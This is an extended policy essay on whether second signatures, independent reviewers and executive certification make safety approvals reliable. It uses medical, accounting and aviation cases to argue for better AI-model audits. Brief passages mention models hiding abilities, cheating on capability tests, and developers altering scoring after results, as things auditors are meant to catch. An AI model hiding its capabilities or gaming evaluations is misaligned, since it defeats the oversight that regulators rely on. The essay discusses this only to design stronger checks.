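For an abortion, two doctors must certify the same ground for a specific woman, as Lansley (2012), then Health Secretary, told Parliament. In January of that year, inspectors from the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health services in England, found that a doctor at a private clinic had been signing forms in advance, so a colleague could authorise an abortion alone on a form with two signatures.

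The government asked the CQC to find out how common this was. CQC (2012) published 249 inspection reports and found clear evidence of pre-signing at 14 locations (about 6 per cent), all run by National Health Service (NHS) trusts. The inspections were unannounced, but the Chief Medical Officer had written to every provider the month before to remind them of the law, so some may have stopped pre-signing by then.

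All 14 trusts ended the practice. The CQC found no evidence that any woman at these locations had received poor care. The missing second opinion could still have mattered legally, if a second doctor would have concluded that no ground applied.

A newspaper investigation that year tested whether prosecutors could enforce the rule. *Hubert, R (on the application of) v Director of Public Prosecutions* (Irwin, 2015) describes how the *Daily Telegraph* sent a pregnant woman to several clinics under a false name, with a reporter, to see whether doctors would authorise an abortion because of the fetus's sex. One of the doctors they filmed received a form that a colleague had already signed and marked to show that he had not seen the patient.

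The Director of Public Prosecutions concluded that there was just enough evidence to charge two doctors with failing to assess the health risks properly, but that prosecuting them was not in the public interest. No guidance explained how doctors should assess those risks or where the threshold lay, so a jury would have had "no yardstick", and different juries might have reached different verdicts on the same facts. He thought the doctors' professional regulator was arguably better placed to judge them. A campaigner later began private prosecutions, but the Director's office stopped them, and the High Court refused her permission to challenge that decision.

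The Act does not require either doctor to see the woman. Department of Health guidance issued after the investigation required only that each doctor have enough evidence about her circumstances to form an opinion in good faith. A doctor can therefore sign lawfully after reading a colleague's notes, but any error in the notes will probably mislead both doctors.

### The argument over the second doctor

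People disagree about requiring a second doctor's signature for an abortion partly because they disagree about its purpose. In 2007, the House of Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology's *Twelfth Report* listed six explanations that witnesses had given: to make sure doctors obeyed the Abortion Act, to protect women, to protect doctors from breaking the law, to have the two doctors police each other, to show that the decision was serious, and to appease opponents of abortion. If the purpose is to show that the decision is serious, the second signature can serve it without ever catching an error.

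Peter Saunders, speaking for the Alive & Kicking alliance, told the Select Committee on Science and Technology that the second signature had nothing to do with medicine or safety. He said its purpose was "to confer immunity upon doctors" who had followed the Act. By his account, Parliament intended the signature to protect doctors who followed the procedure.

Supporters of the requirement argued that abortion differs from other procedures because doctors usually perform it on healthy women, often for social or psychiatric reasons. They saw a good case for involving a relevant specialist, such as a psychiatrist when the stated reason was psychiatric. The Christian Medical Fellowship called the existing process a "sham". Vincent Argent, a doctor, claimed to have seen colleagues sign batches of forms before patients arrived, sign without reading the notes, and sign after the abortion. If these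 witnesses were right, the signatures were not working as a check, but that could be a reason to enforce the rule rather than repeal it.

Opponents, including the British Medical Association, the Royal College of Nursing and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, worried that the requirement delayed abortions. The Royal College of Nursing said that no other medical or surgical procedure needed two doctors' signatures. Others objected that the rule conflicted with a patient's right to make her own decisions. The minister responsible saw no sign of a problem, because 89 per cent of abortions took place in the first trimester. The committee answered that this figure did not rule out delays.

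The committee found no good evidence that the second signature meaningfully protected women or doctors, at least in the first trimester, and it wanted the requirement removed. Two of its members, Nadine Dorries and Bob Spink, proposed an alternative report. Parliament has kept the requirement.

One of the committee's reasons applies to certificates in general. The committee found strong evidence that an early abortion always meets the health ground, because continuing the pregnancy is riskier. Some witnesses disagreed, but if that is right, a second doctor who applies the test correctly can never refuse on that ground in the first trimester, so the second signature adds no information about whether the test is met.

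A second opinion can help more when the answer is in doubt. The RCOG thought that one might be appropriate for a late diagnosis of fetal abnormality, for very young patients and for people with learning disabilities. The committee agreed that this was good practice, but said that such a formal consultation between doctors was separate from having two signatures on a form. For AI models, too, a second reviewer would help more when a model is close to a threshold than when it is far below.

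### Why the other doctors missed Shipman's murders

Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, killed at least 215 of his patients over 24 years. He certified many of the deaths himself, and other doctors then signed the forms that allowed cremation. The Shipman Inquiry's *Death Certification and the Investigation of Deaths by Coroners* (2003), written by the judge Dame Janet Smith, explains why their signatures did not stop him.

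Cremation destroys evidence that investigators could recover from a grave, so regulations from 1903 required more checks before a cremation than before a burial. The doctor who had treated the patient completed Form B. A second doctor was supposed to investigate independently and complete Form C. A medical referee at the crematorium then examined both forms and authorised the cremation.

If three honest doctors each missed 20 per cent of suspicious deaths and their errors were independent, fewer than 1 per cent of those deaths would get past all three. But Shipman was one of the three and the main source of information for the other two. When he lied, they relied on the same false account, and more signatures based on that account could not correct it.

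Shipman would visit the second doctor's surgery and give a full and persuasive history of the patient's illness and death. The second doctor then examined the body, usually briefly, but even a careful examination would have revealed no reason for suspicion. The second doctor did not see the medical records and almost always questioned nobody except Shipman.

The doctor completing Form B usually chose who would complete Form C. The two often worked closely together and sometimes also knew each other socially. Many doctors regarded Form C as a technicality. Those who testified admitted that they had never thought of themselves as policing their colleagues, although that was the form's purpose.

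The Inquiry criticised six of the ten local doctors who had signed most of Shipman's second forms. But it did not think a query about an individual death would have exposed him. He would probably have claimed that the coroner, the official who investigates unexplained deaths, had approved the cause of death, and the second doctor would have believed him. Greater care would have helped much more if the doctors had also had a separate source of information.

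Relatives, nurses and other people who knew about the death were such a source, and Form C recorded whether the second doctor had questioned any of them. Some crematoria required the doctor to have questioned at least one, but the crematorium that handled many of Shipman's victims did not. Shipman lied on Form B knowing that relatives would never see it, so they could have contradicted him. The Inquiry concluded that a duty to question them would have been a real deterrent and would probably have led to his detection at some stage. Nobody can prove that, but Shipman would have had to tell a story that convinced both a colleague and the family.

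The third doctor, the medical referee, added even less. One referee authorised the cremation of 176 of Shipman's patients, 107 of whom he had killed. She dealt with about 2,000 deaths a year, so Shipman's patients did not stand out. She and her deputy mainly checked that doctors had filled in the forms correctly. Neither had received formal training or ever ordered an autopsy. The Inquiry judged a purely clerical check to be "completely without value".

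Officials had known for decades that the system was weak. In 1971, a government committee called the second form valueless and recommended abolishing it, because it considered the risk of secret murder negligible. The committee was right about the form, but it underestimated the risk, since Shipman began killing about four years later. The British Medical Association opposed abolition, arguing that the procedure was a valuable safeguard, and attempts to strengthen the procedure also failed. The three doctors involved in each cremation together earned just under £100 in fees.

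### The medical examiners who replaced the second form

The Home Office's *Report of the Review into Death Certification* (2001) had already proposed a new official, the medical examiner, to check causes of death. Later inquiries into poor care at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire and Morecambe Bay also recommended medical examiners, as did an inquiry into children's deaths in Northern Ireland, according to The Detail's *Shipman judge calls for lessons to finally be learned from Hyponatraemia Inquiry*.

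England and Wales suspended the cremation form that a second doctor had to complete during the COVID-19 pandemic, and later abolished it. Since September 2024, a medical examiner has had to review every death there that a coroner does not investigate, whether the body is buried or cremated.

A medical examiner is a senior doctor who did not treat the patient. The examiner reads the medical records, discusses the cause of death with the treating doctor, gives the family a chance to raise concerns, and can send a suspicious case to the coroner. These duties give the examiner the separate evidence that Shipman's colleagues lacked, and the treating doctor no longer chooses who checks the certificate.

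Medical examiners are not fully independent. In England, NHS trusts employ most of them, so an examiner may have to question care that his or her own employer provided. To limit that pressure, examiners also answer to a national medical examiner on professional matters. Two years is too short to tell whether the system would catch another Shipman, since doctors who murder their patients are very rare.

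### Second opinions in mental health care

In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 1983 uses second opinions for decisions about whether to detain a person in hospital and whether to treat a detained patient without consent.

Detaining someone for assessment or treatment normally requires recommendations from two doctors. Both must personally examine the person, and at least one must be officially approved as a specialist in mental disorder. Regulations bar pairs of doctors with certain financial, professional or personal ties. An approved mental health professional, usually a social worker, then interviews the person and decides whether to apply for detention.

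The approved mental health professional can refuse to apply for detention even if both doctors recommend it. Someone from another profession may notice things that two psychiatrists miss, such as a relative who could provide support at home. The professional's errors should therefore be less correlated with the doctors' errors, although all three may still rely on the same medical history. In an emergency, a hospital can hold a person for up to 72 hours on one doctor's recommendation.

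Staff can usually give a detained patient medication for a mental disorder for three months without consent. To continue after that, they generally need either the patient's consent or a certificate from a second opinion appointed doctor. In England, the Care Quality Commission appoints this doctor, so the treating psychiatrist cannot choose who it is. The appointed doctor must consult a nurse and another professional involved in the patient's care. Since a court ruling in 2002, appointed doctors have also had to give written reasons for approving treatment against the will of a patient who is able to decide.

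The CQC received 15,689 requests for these second opinions in 2023/24, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. The treatment plan stayed the same for 77 per cent of patients. The appointed doctors therefore seem to have changed a substantial minority of plans, which is good evidence that they did more than sign forms. By contrast, the crematorium referees who reviewed Shipman's cases had never referred a death to the coroner.

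The figure does not measure whether patients benefited. A change might have been a large cut in a dangerous dose or a small correction. If a plan was unchanged, it might have been right, or both doctors might have made the same mistake. Some psychiatrists may also propose more cautious plans because they expect a review, and the figure would count that benefit as agreement.

Independent reviewers are hard to find. CQC's *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2023/24* reports a shortage of doctors willing to give second opinions and concern about whether the service can last. When emergency authority for treatment expires before a second doctor is available, patients and staff can end up in what Mills & Reeve call "legal limbo". A law requiring two independent reviewers for each AI model could cause similar delays, because qualified verifiers are also scarce.

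### When nurses check each other's work

Nurses double-check medicines far more often than anyone certifies a death or an AI model, so researchers can count the errors. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital, then compared what the nurses had given with the patients' records.

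Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Only 36 doses, or 1 per cent, received an independent check, in which the second nurse worked without being influenced by the first. For another 92.5 per cent, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by saying the expected dose aloud. The rest received an incomplete check or none.

Where policy required a double-check, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a check, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher, so the study does not rule out a moderate benefit. It also provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because so few took place.

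When nurses chose to double-check a dose that policy did not require them to, the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower than for similar doses that nobody double-checked. Nurses might take more care over a check they have chosen to make. But the researchers did not assign the checks at random, so the nurses or situations may have differed in other ways.

Double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. A hospital could use some of that time for fewer but truly independent checks of the most dangerous medicines. A trial could test whether that would prevent more errors.

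### What a second signature for an AI model would need

The medical schemes give the second signer very different amounts of information and independence.

| | Who chooses the second signer | Evidence the second signer uses | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abortion Act** | The Act has no rule | Enough to form an opinion in good faith, without having to see the woman | Stops the abortion unless another doctor agrees |
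| **Cremation Form C (abolished)** | Usually the first doctor | The body and the first doctor's account | Stopped the cremation unless another doctor signed or a coroner took over |
| **Medical examiner** | The local medical examiner's office | Medical records, the treating doctor and the family's concerns | Leads to a corrected certificate or a referral to the coroner |
| **Detention** | Usually the mental health professional who arranges the assessment | The doctor's own examination | Stops the detention unless another doctor recommends it |
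| **Second opinion on treatment** | The health regulator | The patient, the records and two other staff | Stops the treatment, except in urgent cases |

Whether a second signature makes a certificate more reliable depends mostly on whether the reviewers use separate evidence. If two reviewers of an AI model rely on the same report, as Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer do, weak elicitation will mislead them both. One reviewer could instead examine the developer's results while the other tests a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The second reviewer should write down a conclusion before seeing the first one's, which could otherwise influence it, as one nurse can influence another. They should also use different tests, because two teams using the same saturated test will share its errors.

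The developer also should not choose the second reviewer. In the earlier invented example, four verifiers put the chance that a model leads to an attack at 5, 12, 20 and 27 per cent, and the model passed if the figure was below about 15 per cent. A developer that needed two signatures could hire the two verifiers with the lowest estimates and pass. If an agency picked two at random, both would approve the model in only one of the six possible pairs. Random selection does not show which estimate is right, but it stops the developer from picking the verifiers most likely to approve its model.

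A second reviewer needs the power to refuse to sign, and the refusal has to have consequences. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a single verifier's adverse opinion would not stop a developer from selling a model unless officials found an imminent catastrophic risk. Adding a second verifier without changing that rule would mainly produce another report.

The bill's compliance auditor and its verifier would both sign reports on the largest developers, but they would answer different questions. Neither would confirm the other's finding, so their reports would be closer to two separately signed reports than to one double-checked report.

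Reviewers should also record their disagreements. If one puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent and the other at 20 per cent, a joint certificate that the risk is "acceptable" would hide their most useful finding. Publishing both estimates, with reasons, would show officials where to look and make it harder for either reviewer to sign just to be polite.

A regulator could measure how closely two reviewers' errors are correlated by planting a serious fault in each of 100 case files and having both reviewers check them separately. If each reviewer missed 20 faults and 12 of those were the same, the correlation would be 0.5. If only four were the same, it would be zero. The faults could include a missing test, an altered score or a model trained to hide an ability. Reviewers would probably be more careful if they knew the exercise was under way, so the regulator would learn more by mixing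 the planted cases with real ones.

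## What changes when executives and auditors must sign for a company's controls?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every US public company to sign for its accounts and the controls used to prepare them. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also report on the controls, and a public board inspects the auditors. Congress passed the Act after accounting frauds destroyed the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, had told Congress that he knew of no arrangements designed to hide its debts or inflate its profits.

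Some reformers want a similar law for AI. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) argues that AI developers report on their own safety without outside verification or personal liability for misrepresentation, much as companies reported their profits before 2002. It proposes personal certification, independent audits, internal controls and an oversight body.

### What the executives certify

Under section 302 of the Act, the two executives sign a certificate with each quarterly and annual report. They state that:

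- they have reviewed the report
- to their knowledge, it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and the accounts fairly present the company's finances
- they are responsible for the company's controls, have designed them so that important information reaches them, and have evaluated whether they work
- they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in them.

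Internal controls are routines that keep the accounts accurate, such as having one employee approve a payment and another make it. Executives certify that the accounts are accurate "to their knowledge", which protects an executive who honestly didn't know about a false figure. But they also certify that they have set up controls to bring them such information, so they cannot defend themselves just by showing that nobody told them.

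Section 906 requires another certificate, which carries criminal penalties. An executive who signs it knowing that the report does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the executive also acts wilfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years.

Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under these penalties. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to crimes connected with a fraud of about $2.7 billion, and one, Weston Smith, admitted certifying false accounts. Scrushy had also signed, but his signature did not prove that he knew the accounts were false. He said that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

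The Act also penalizes executives financially regardless of what they knew. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can recover the bonuses the two executives received, and the profits they made from selling the company's shares, in the year after the company first published the false figures. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that this applies even if the executives took no part in the misconduct.

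### The outside auditor and the inspector

Section 404(a) requires managers to report each year on whether the company's controls over its accounts are effective. Under section 404(b), an outside auditor must test the controls and give its own opinion. Congress permanently exempted the smallest public companies from section 404(b) in 2010.

Besides using the executives' report, the auditor can follow a sale from the customer's order to the bank statement, or check whether a manager approved a payment.

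The Act also limits the auditor's ties to the company. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Audit firms can no longer design a client's accounting systems and then audit them. A committee of independent directors, rather than the chief executive, hires and pays the auditor.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets auditing standards and inspects audit firms, every year if they have more than 100 public-company clients and at least once every three years otherwise. Its inspectors select audits and examine the evidence behind each opinion. The board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for a year and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then, which gives the firm a reason to act quickly.

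### Do executives' certificates improve accounts?

The evidence on certification alone is mixed. In June 2002, just before the Act passed, the SEC ordered the top executives of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that the certificates had no significant effect on share prices, trading volume or volatility. Hirtle (2006) studied 42 banking companies covered by the order and found that their shares rose slightly when the executives certified. Banks' accounts are hard for outsiders to judge, so investors might learn more from a signature at a bank than from one at a manufacturer.

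Share prices can show whether investors learned something, but not whether executives took more care. Lobo and Zhou (2006), in *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, found that companies reported more cautiously after the new rules, in that they recognised losses sooner and less of their profit came from managers' own estimates. The signing requirement may not have caused the change, because the study compared companies before and after 2002, and executives had also just seen Enron's leaders lose their careers and Arthur Andersen collapse.

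### Do outside auditors find weak controls?

Companies' own reviews miss many weaknesses. Bedard and Graham (2011) found in audit firms' records that auditors, rather than the companies, detected about three-quarters of the control weaknesses still uncorrected at year-end. The auditors usually found them by testing the controls. Companies also tended to rate the weaknesses as less serious than their auditors did.

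Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) studied small companies that were exempt from the auditor's report on controls between 2007 and 2014. They estimated that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees. But some companies wrongly reported that their controls worked, and the researchers estimated that failing to fix the problems reduced those companies' later earnings by $719 million. Share prices were also slow to reflect another $935 million in lost value. These figures depend on estimates of which companies had misreported, because nobody had audited their controls.

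Auditors miss weaknesses too. Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only about a third had disclosed the weaknesses while the accounts were wrong. A company can therefore get a clean report on its controls shortly before they turn out to have been inadequate. The result does not mean that two-thirds of all control reports are false, because the study covered only companies whose accounts had failed.

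Inspection seems to make auditors more careful. Some foreign governments barred PCAOB inspectors from local audit firms, which allowed Lamoreaux (2016) to compare firms the PCAOB could inspect with firms it could not. The firms it could inspect reported more control weaknesses and more doubts about whether clients would survive, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began, which makes it more likely that inspection caused the difference.

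### How often inspectors find inadequate audits

The PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that audit quality continued to improve across a broad range of firms in 2025. *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reports better results for the six largest firms. In Canada, the regulator CPAB (2026) found significant problems in 23 per cent of the 120 audit files it inspected in 2025, down from 34 per cent in 2023.

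These rates count audits that lacked enough evidence, and the accounts may still have been correct, for example if an auditor tested too few sales but the company had recorded them all properly. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better than the inspected ones. Even so, auditors with professional qualifications, detailed standards and a real chance of inspection often signed opinions without enough evidence. AI auditors have none of these in a comparable form, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

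Better inspection results also coincided with weaker enforcement. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) counts 39 SEC and PCAOB actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. Penalties fell by 66 per cent to $17.9 million. The PCAOB imposed 98 per cent of its penalties before its chair resigned in July. An AI inspector could likewise enforce the rules much less after a change of leadership, even if the law stayed the same.

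### Does a personal signature make people more careful?

Since 2009, the partner in charge of an audit in Britain has signed the report in his or her own name as well as the firm's. Under the law, being named in the report does not add to the partner's civil liability, so any effect should come mainly from concern for reputation.

*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compares British audits before and after the lead partner had to sign the audit report. After the change, profits depended less on unusual estimates, companies were less likely to narrowly meet an earnings target, and auditors qualified their opinions more often. Audit fees also appeared to rise, perhaps because partners did more work. But the rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. Comparisons with companies elsewhere can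 reduce that problem but not remove it.

Studies in other countries found less evidence of improvement. Blay and colleagues (2014) found no clear improvement after the Netherlands introduced a similar rule. Since 2017, American audit firms have had to publicly name the partner in charge, though the partner does not have to sign personally. Cunningham and colleagues (2019) found little evidence that this disclosure improved audits. A personal signature may help in some conditions, but on its own it is a weak basis for a safety regime.

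The claim that people are more honest if they sign a form before filling it in, rather than afterwards, turned out to be unreliable. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) had reported that in one laboratory experiment, 37 per cent of those who signed first overstated their results on a puzzle task, compared with 79 per cent of those who signed last. They also reported a field study in which car insurance customers who signed first declared about 10 per cent more miles, which could raise their premiums.

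The same researchers tried again in *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) and found no effect in five related experiments with 4,559 people, or in a direct repeat of the laboratory experiment with 1,235. In 2021, the research blog Data Colada published strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. For example, customers were about as likely to have driven 45,000 miles as 15,000, which would be very strange for real drivers. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021.

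The failed replication concerns where people sign, so it does not show that signatures are useless. It is also weak evidence about executives who may go to prison for a false certificate. But legislators should not expect a signature to make people honest merely by reminding them of their duties.

### How accounting rules give the signature its content

WorldCom's fraud shows why an executive's signature on accounts can have a fairly definite meaning. WorldCom paid other telephone companies to carry its customers' calls. Accounting rules required it to subtract these payments from its profit in the same year, as an ordinary running cost, but it recorded billions of dollars of them as long-term investments.

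Suppose, with invented figures, that a company pays $1 billion for calls in one year. Accounting rules require it to subtract the full $1 billion from that year's profit. If it instead treats the payment as an investment that lasts ten years, it subtracts only $100 million that year, so its profit looks $900 million higher. WorldCom's internal auditors could tell that entries like these were wrong because the rules already specified how to record the payments.

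Accounting standards also leave room for judgment. A mistake matters only if it is "material", and accountants often start by asking whether it exceeds 5 per cent of profit before tax. If a company's pre-tax profit is $100 million, an $8 million error would probably be material. The SEC's staff warn against relying on the percentage alone, because a much smaller error could turn a loss into a profit. The requirement that financial reports "fairly present" a company's finances also leaves some room for judgment, since the SEC has said it requires more than following the accounting rules.

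The judgment about controls has similar limits. Managers must compare the company's controls with a recognised framework, usually one published by a group of accounting bodies known as COSO. A "material weakness" exists if there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or catch a material error in time. If a company has even one, neither its managers nor its auditor can report that its controls are effective.

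AI developers have no equivalent set of rules. If a filter lets through 2 per cent of dangerous biology questions, no shared standard determines whether that is a material weakness, so two honest executives could sign opposite certificates based on the same test results.

Governments could fill part of this gap by publishing their own criteria, but the US government has kept some of them secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a framework under which developers give officials access to models for up to 30 days before release. The White House says it will not publish the framework. De Mooy compares this with export controls on encryption, where the government published technical limits but kept its assessment methods classified. A similar arrangement for AI would give executives definite limits to certify against without giving attackers the details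 of the tests.

### Perjury in SB 1047

The June 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required an AI developer's chief technology officer, or a more senior officer, to sign a yearly certificate of compliance "under penalty of perjury", which can carry a prison sentence. The certificate would have had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and assess the risk that the developer's safety protocol would be insufficient. Governor Newsom later vetoed the bill.

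Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, rejected this, saying that perjury requires a deliberate lie. He was mostly right, but California law also treats a person who states something without qualification, not knowing whether it is true, as if they had knowingly lied. An officer who signed without checking might therefore have been at risk.

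Some of what the officer had to certify was easy to check. The protocol had to name specific tests and results in enough detail for an outsider to see whether the developer had followed it. Other requirements were vaguer. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" about the model's hazards, but the bill's only definition of that term was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. The developer also had to hold back a model that posed an "unreasonable risk". Prosecutors could have proved that an officer lied about running a test, but they would have struggled to prove that an officer lied about believing a risk was reasonable.

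The final text the California Legislature passed in August 2024 replaced the certificate with a signed "statement of compliance" and dropped the threat of perjury. But it also required the officer to describe how he or she had verified compliance, including the documents reviewed, the tests performed and any outsiders relied on. This would have helped readers distinguish an officer who examined the raw results from one who read a short summary. The text also required the lead auditor to sign the yearly outside audit, and auditors who knowingly or recklessly broke the audit rules could have owed up to $10 million for related violations.

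### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The accord has several of the same layers as Sarbanes-Oxley, but little of what makes them enforceable under that law.

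| | Sarbanes-Oxley | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| **Controls** | Managers assess them against a recognised framework | "Robust" controls that each company designs |
| **Internal review** | Executives evaluate the controls. New York Stock Exchange rules also require an internal audit team | An internal team checks that the controls work |
| **Executives' certificate** | Every quarter | None |
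| **Outside auditor** | A registered firm that follows the PCAOB's standards | "An independent external auditor or evaluator", with no stated qualifications |
| **Board committee** | Independent directors hire, pay and oversee the auditor | An independent committee oversees and receives reports |
| **Public report** | Required | Not required |
| **Inspector of auditors** | The PCAOB | None |
| **Penalties** | Fines, prison and loss of bonuses | None |

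A chief executive who signs company accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley vouches for what the company has already done. The leaders who signed the accord only promised to set up controls and have somebody check them, and nobody certified that any company's controls worked.

The accord commits each company to controls that monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". This could be a weak test, because the company decides what the controls are meant to do. If a developer designed a filter to block only the most obvious requests for help with a weapon, the filter could operate as intended and still miss the less obvious ones.

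National Law Review notes that the accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it "morally binding". It adds that the public may have to take a company's word for whether it passed an audit. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, reports that the companies will meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. These meetings could eventually produce common rules, but the audited companies would write them.

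The accord says it may later make sense to turn these commitments into law. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has until early February 2027 to recommend how to oversee AI. Clayton says in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) that companies are responsible when their products hack other organisations, and that the government must turn the accord's commitments into action. His task force is considering mandatory incident reports, which would help auditors check whether a developer's controls had failed.

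### What auditors want from the accord

Auditors have criticised the accord for leaving their role undefined. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai 2026), the head of the assessment firm Schellman argues that two developers could keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that examined only a few controls, or that had helped design them. Customers could then mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and independent reviews of auditors' work.

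Another auditor made a similar case in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), arguing that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Both auditors have a commercial interest in such rules. Schellman sells AI assessments, and strict qualifications could bring established firms more work while keeping out cheaper or newer rivals. Their main criticism, that the accord does not define an independent auditor, is still right, and anyone can check it.

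California has begun to supply some of these rules. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), AI auditors who check compliance with state law will have to register from 2029. They may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports and supporting records for at least ten years. A later executive order brought some deadlines forward by about a year. These rules cover who may audit and how, but they don't provide the missing standard for how much risk is too much.

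### What AI executives could certify now

Legislators could adopt the parts of Sarbanes-Oxley that don't depend on accounting rules without waiting for an agreed standard of safety. Section 302 makes executives vouch for facts about their own conduct, such as whether they have told the auditor about known weaknesses. An AI executive could similarly certify that:

- the risk report includes every test result that bears on a threshold, including unfavourable ones
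- the testers had a version of the model that does not refuse requests
- the report discloses any change to the threshold or the scoring rules after the results came in
- the company has told its auditor about every serious failure of its safeguards that it knows of
- staff who find signs of a dangerous capability can report them directly to the executives who sign.

Investigators could check these statements against emails, test logs and interviews. For instance, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. If a developer changed its scoring rule after seeing such results and hid the change, investigators could prove its certificate was false without agreeing on how capable the model was.

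An executive could truthfully certify all five statements and still release a dangerous model. Requiring executives to certify that a model's risk is "acceptable" would not solve this problem while the word has no agreed meaning.

The penalties should match what prosecutors can prove. Prison makes sense for an executive who knowingly hides a test result, but knowledge is often hard to prove, as it was with Scrushy. A law could also let the government recover executives' bonuses whenever misconduct forces a developer to correct a certified test report. Executives would then have a reason to look for errors before signing, even if they could later persuade a jury that they hadn't known of any.

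## What happened when safety approval was delegated to manufacturers and private inspectors?

Regulators often let a manufacturer or a private inspector decide whether a product meets a safety standard. This saves public money, and the people closest to a product may understand it best. But it also gives the decision to someone who may lose money by rejecting the product. The table covers four industries and an Indian pollution scheme that researchers later tested with a randomized experiment. It shows how delegation worked in each before the main reforms.

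| | Standard | Who applied it | Who chose and paid them | What the regulator rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Boeing 737 MAX** | Federal airworthiness rules, including numerical limits on failures | Boeing employees acting for the regulator | Boeing | The parts of the design it had not delegated |
| **US food ingredients** | "Generally recognized as safe" | The company's staff, consultants or expert panel | The company | Only what the company chose to submit |
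| **European medical devices** | General safety requirements and the approved design | A private "notified body" | The manufacturer | Mostly the notified body's competence |
| **English buildings** | Walls must "adequately resist" the spread of fire | A council or a private inspector | The developer | Very little |
| **Factories in Gujarat** | Numerical pollution limits | A private audit firm | The factory | Some factories, but rarely the audits |

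### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before American airlines can fly it, but it lets large manufacturers determine on its behalf whether parts of a design comply with its rules. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees had this authority, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Until 2009, the FAA appointed the engineers who did this work, and they reported to the FAA. Boeing then began to select them, and they reported to Boeing managers. For the 737 MAX, the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

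Boeing added software called MCAS to make the 737 MAX handle like older 737s. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the plane was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. In two crashes within five months, in 2018 and 2019, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020).

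FAA rules do not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is. Boeing could use one sensor for MCAS because it had rated a malfunction as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would correct it within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines about this result. Business Jet Traveler reports that no rule required it to, though the House committee called its silence "inexcusable". The committee also found that a Boeing employee with delegated authority had raised concerns inside the company in 2016 without passing them to the FAA.

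Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development. Key FAA engineers did not know this and judged the risk based on a weaker version of the software.

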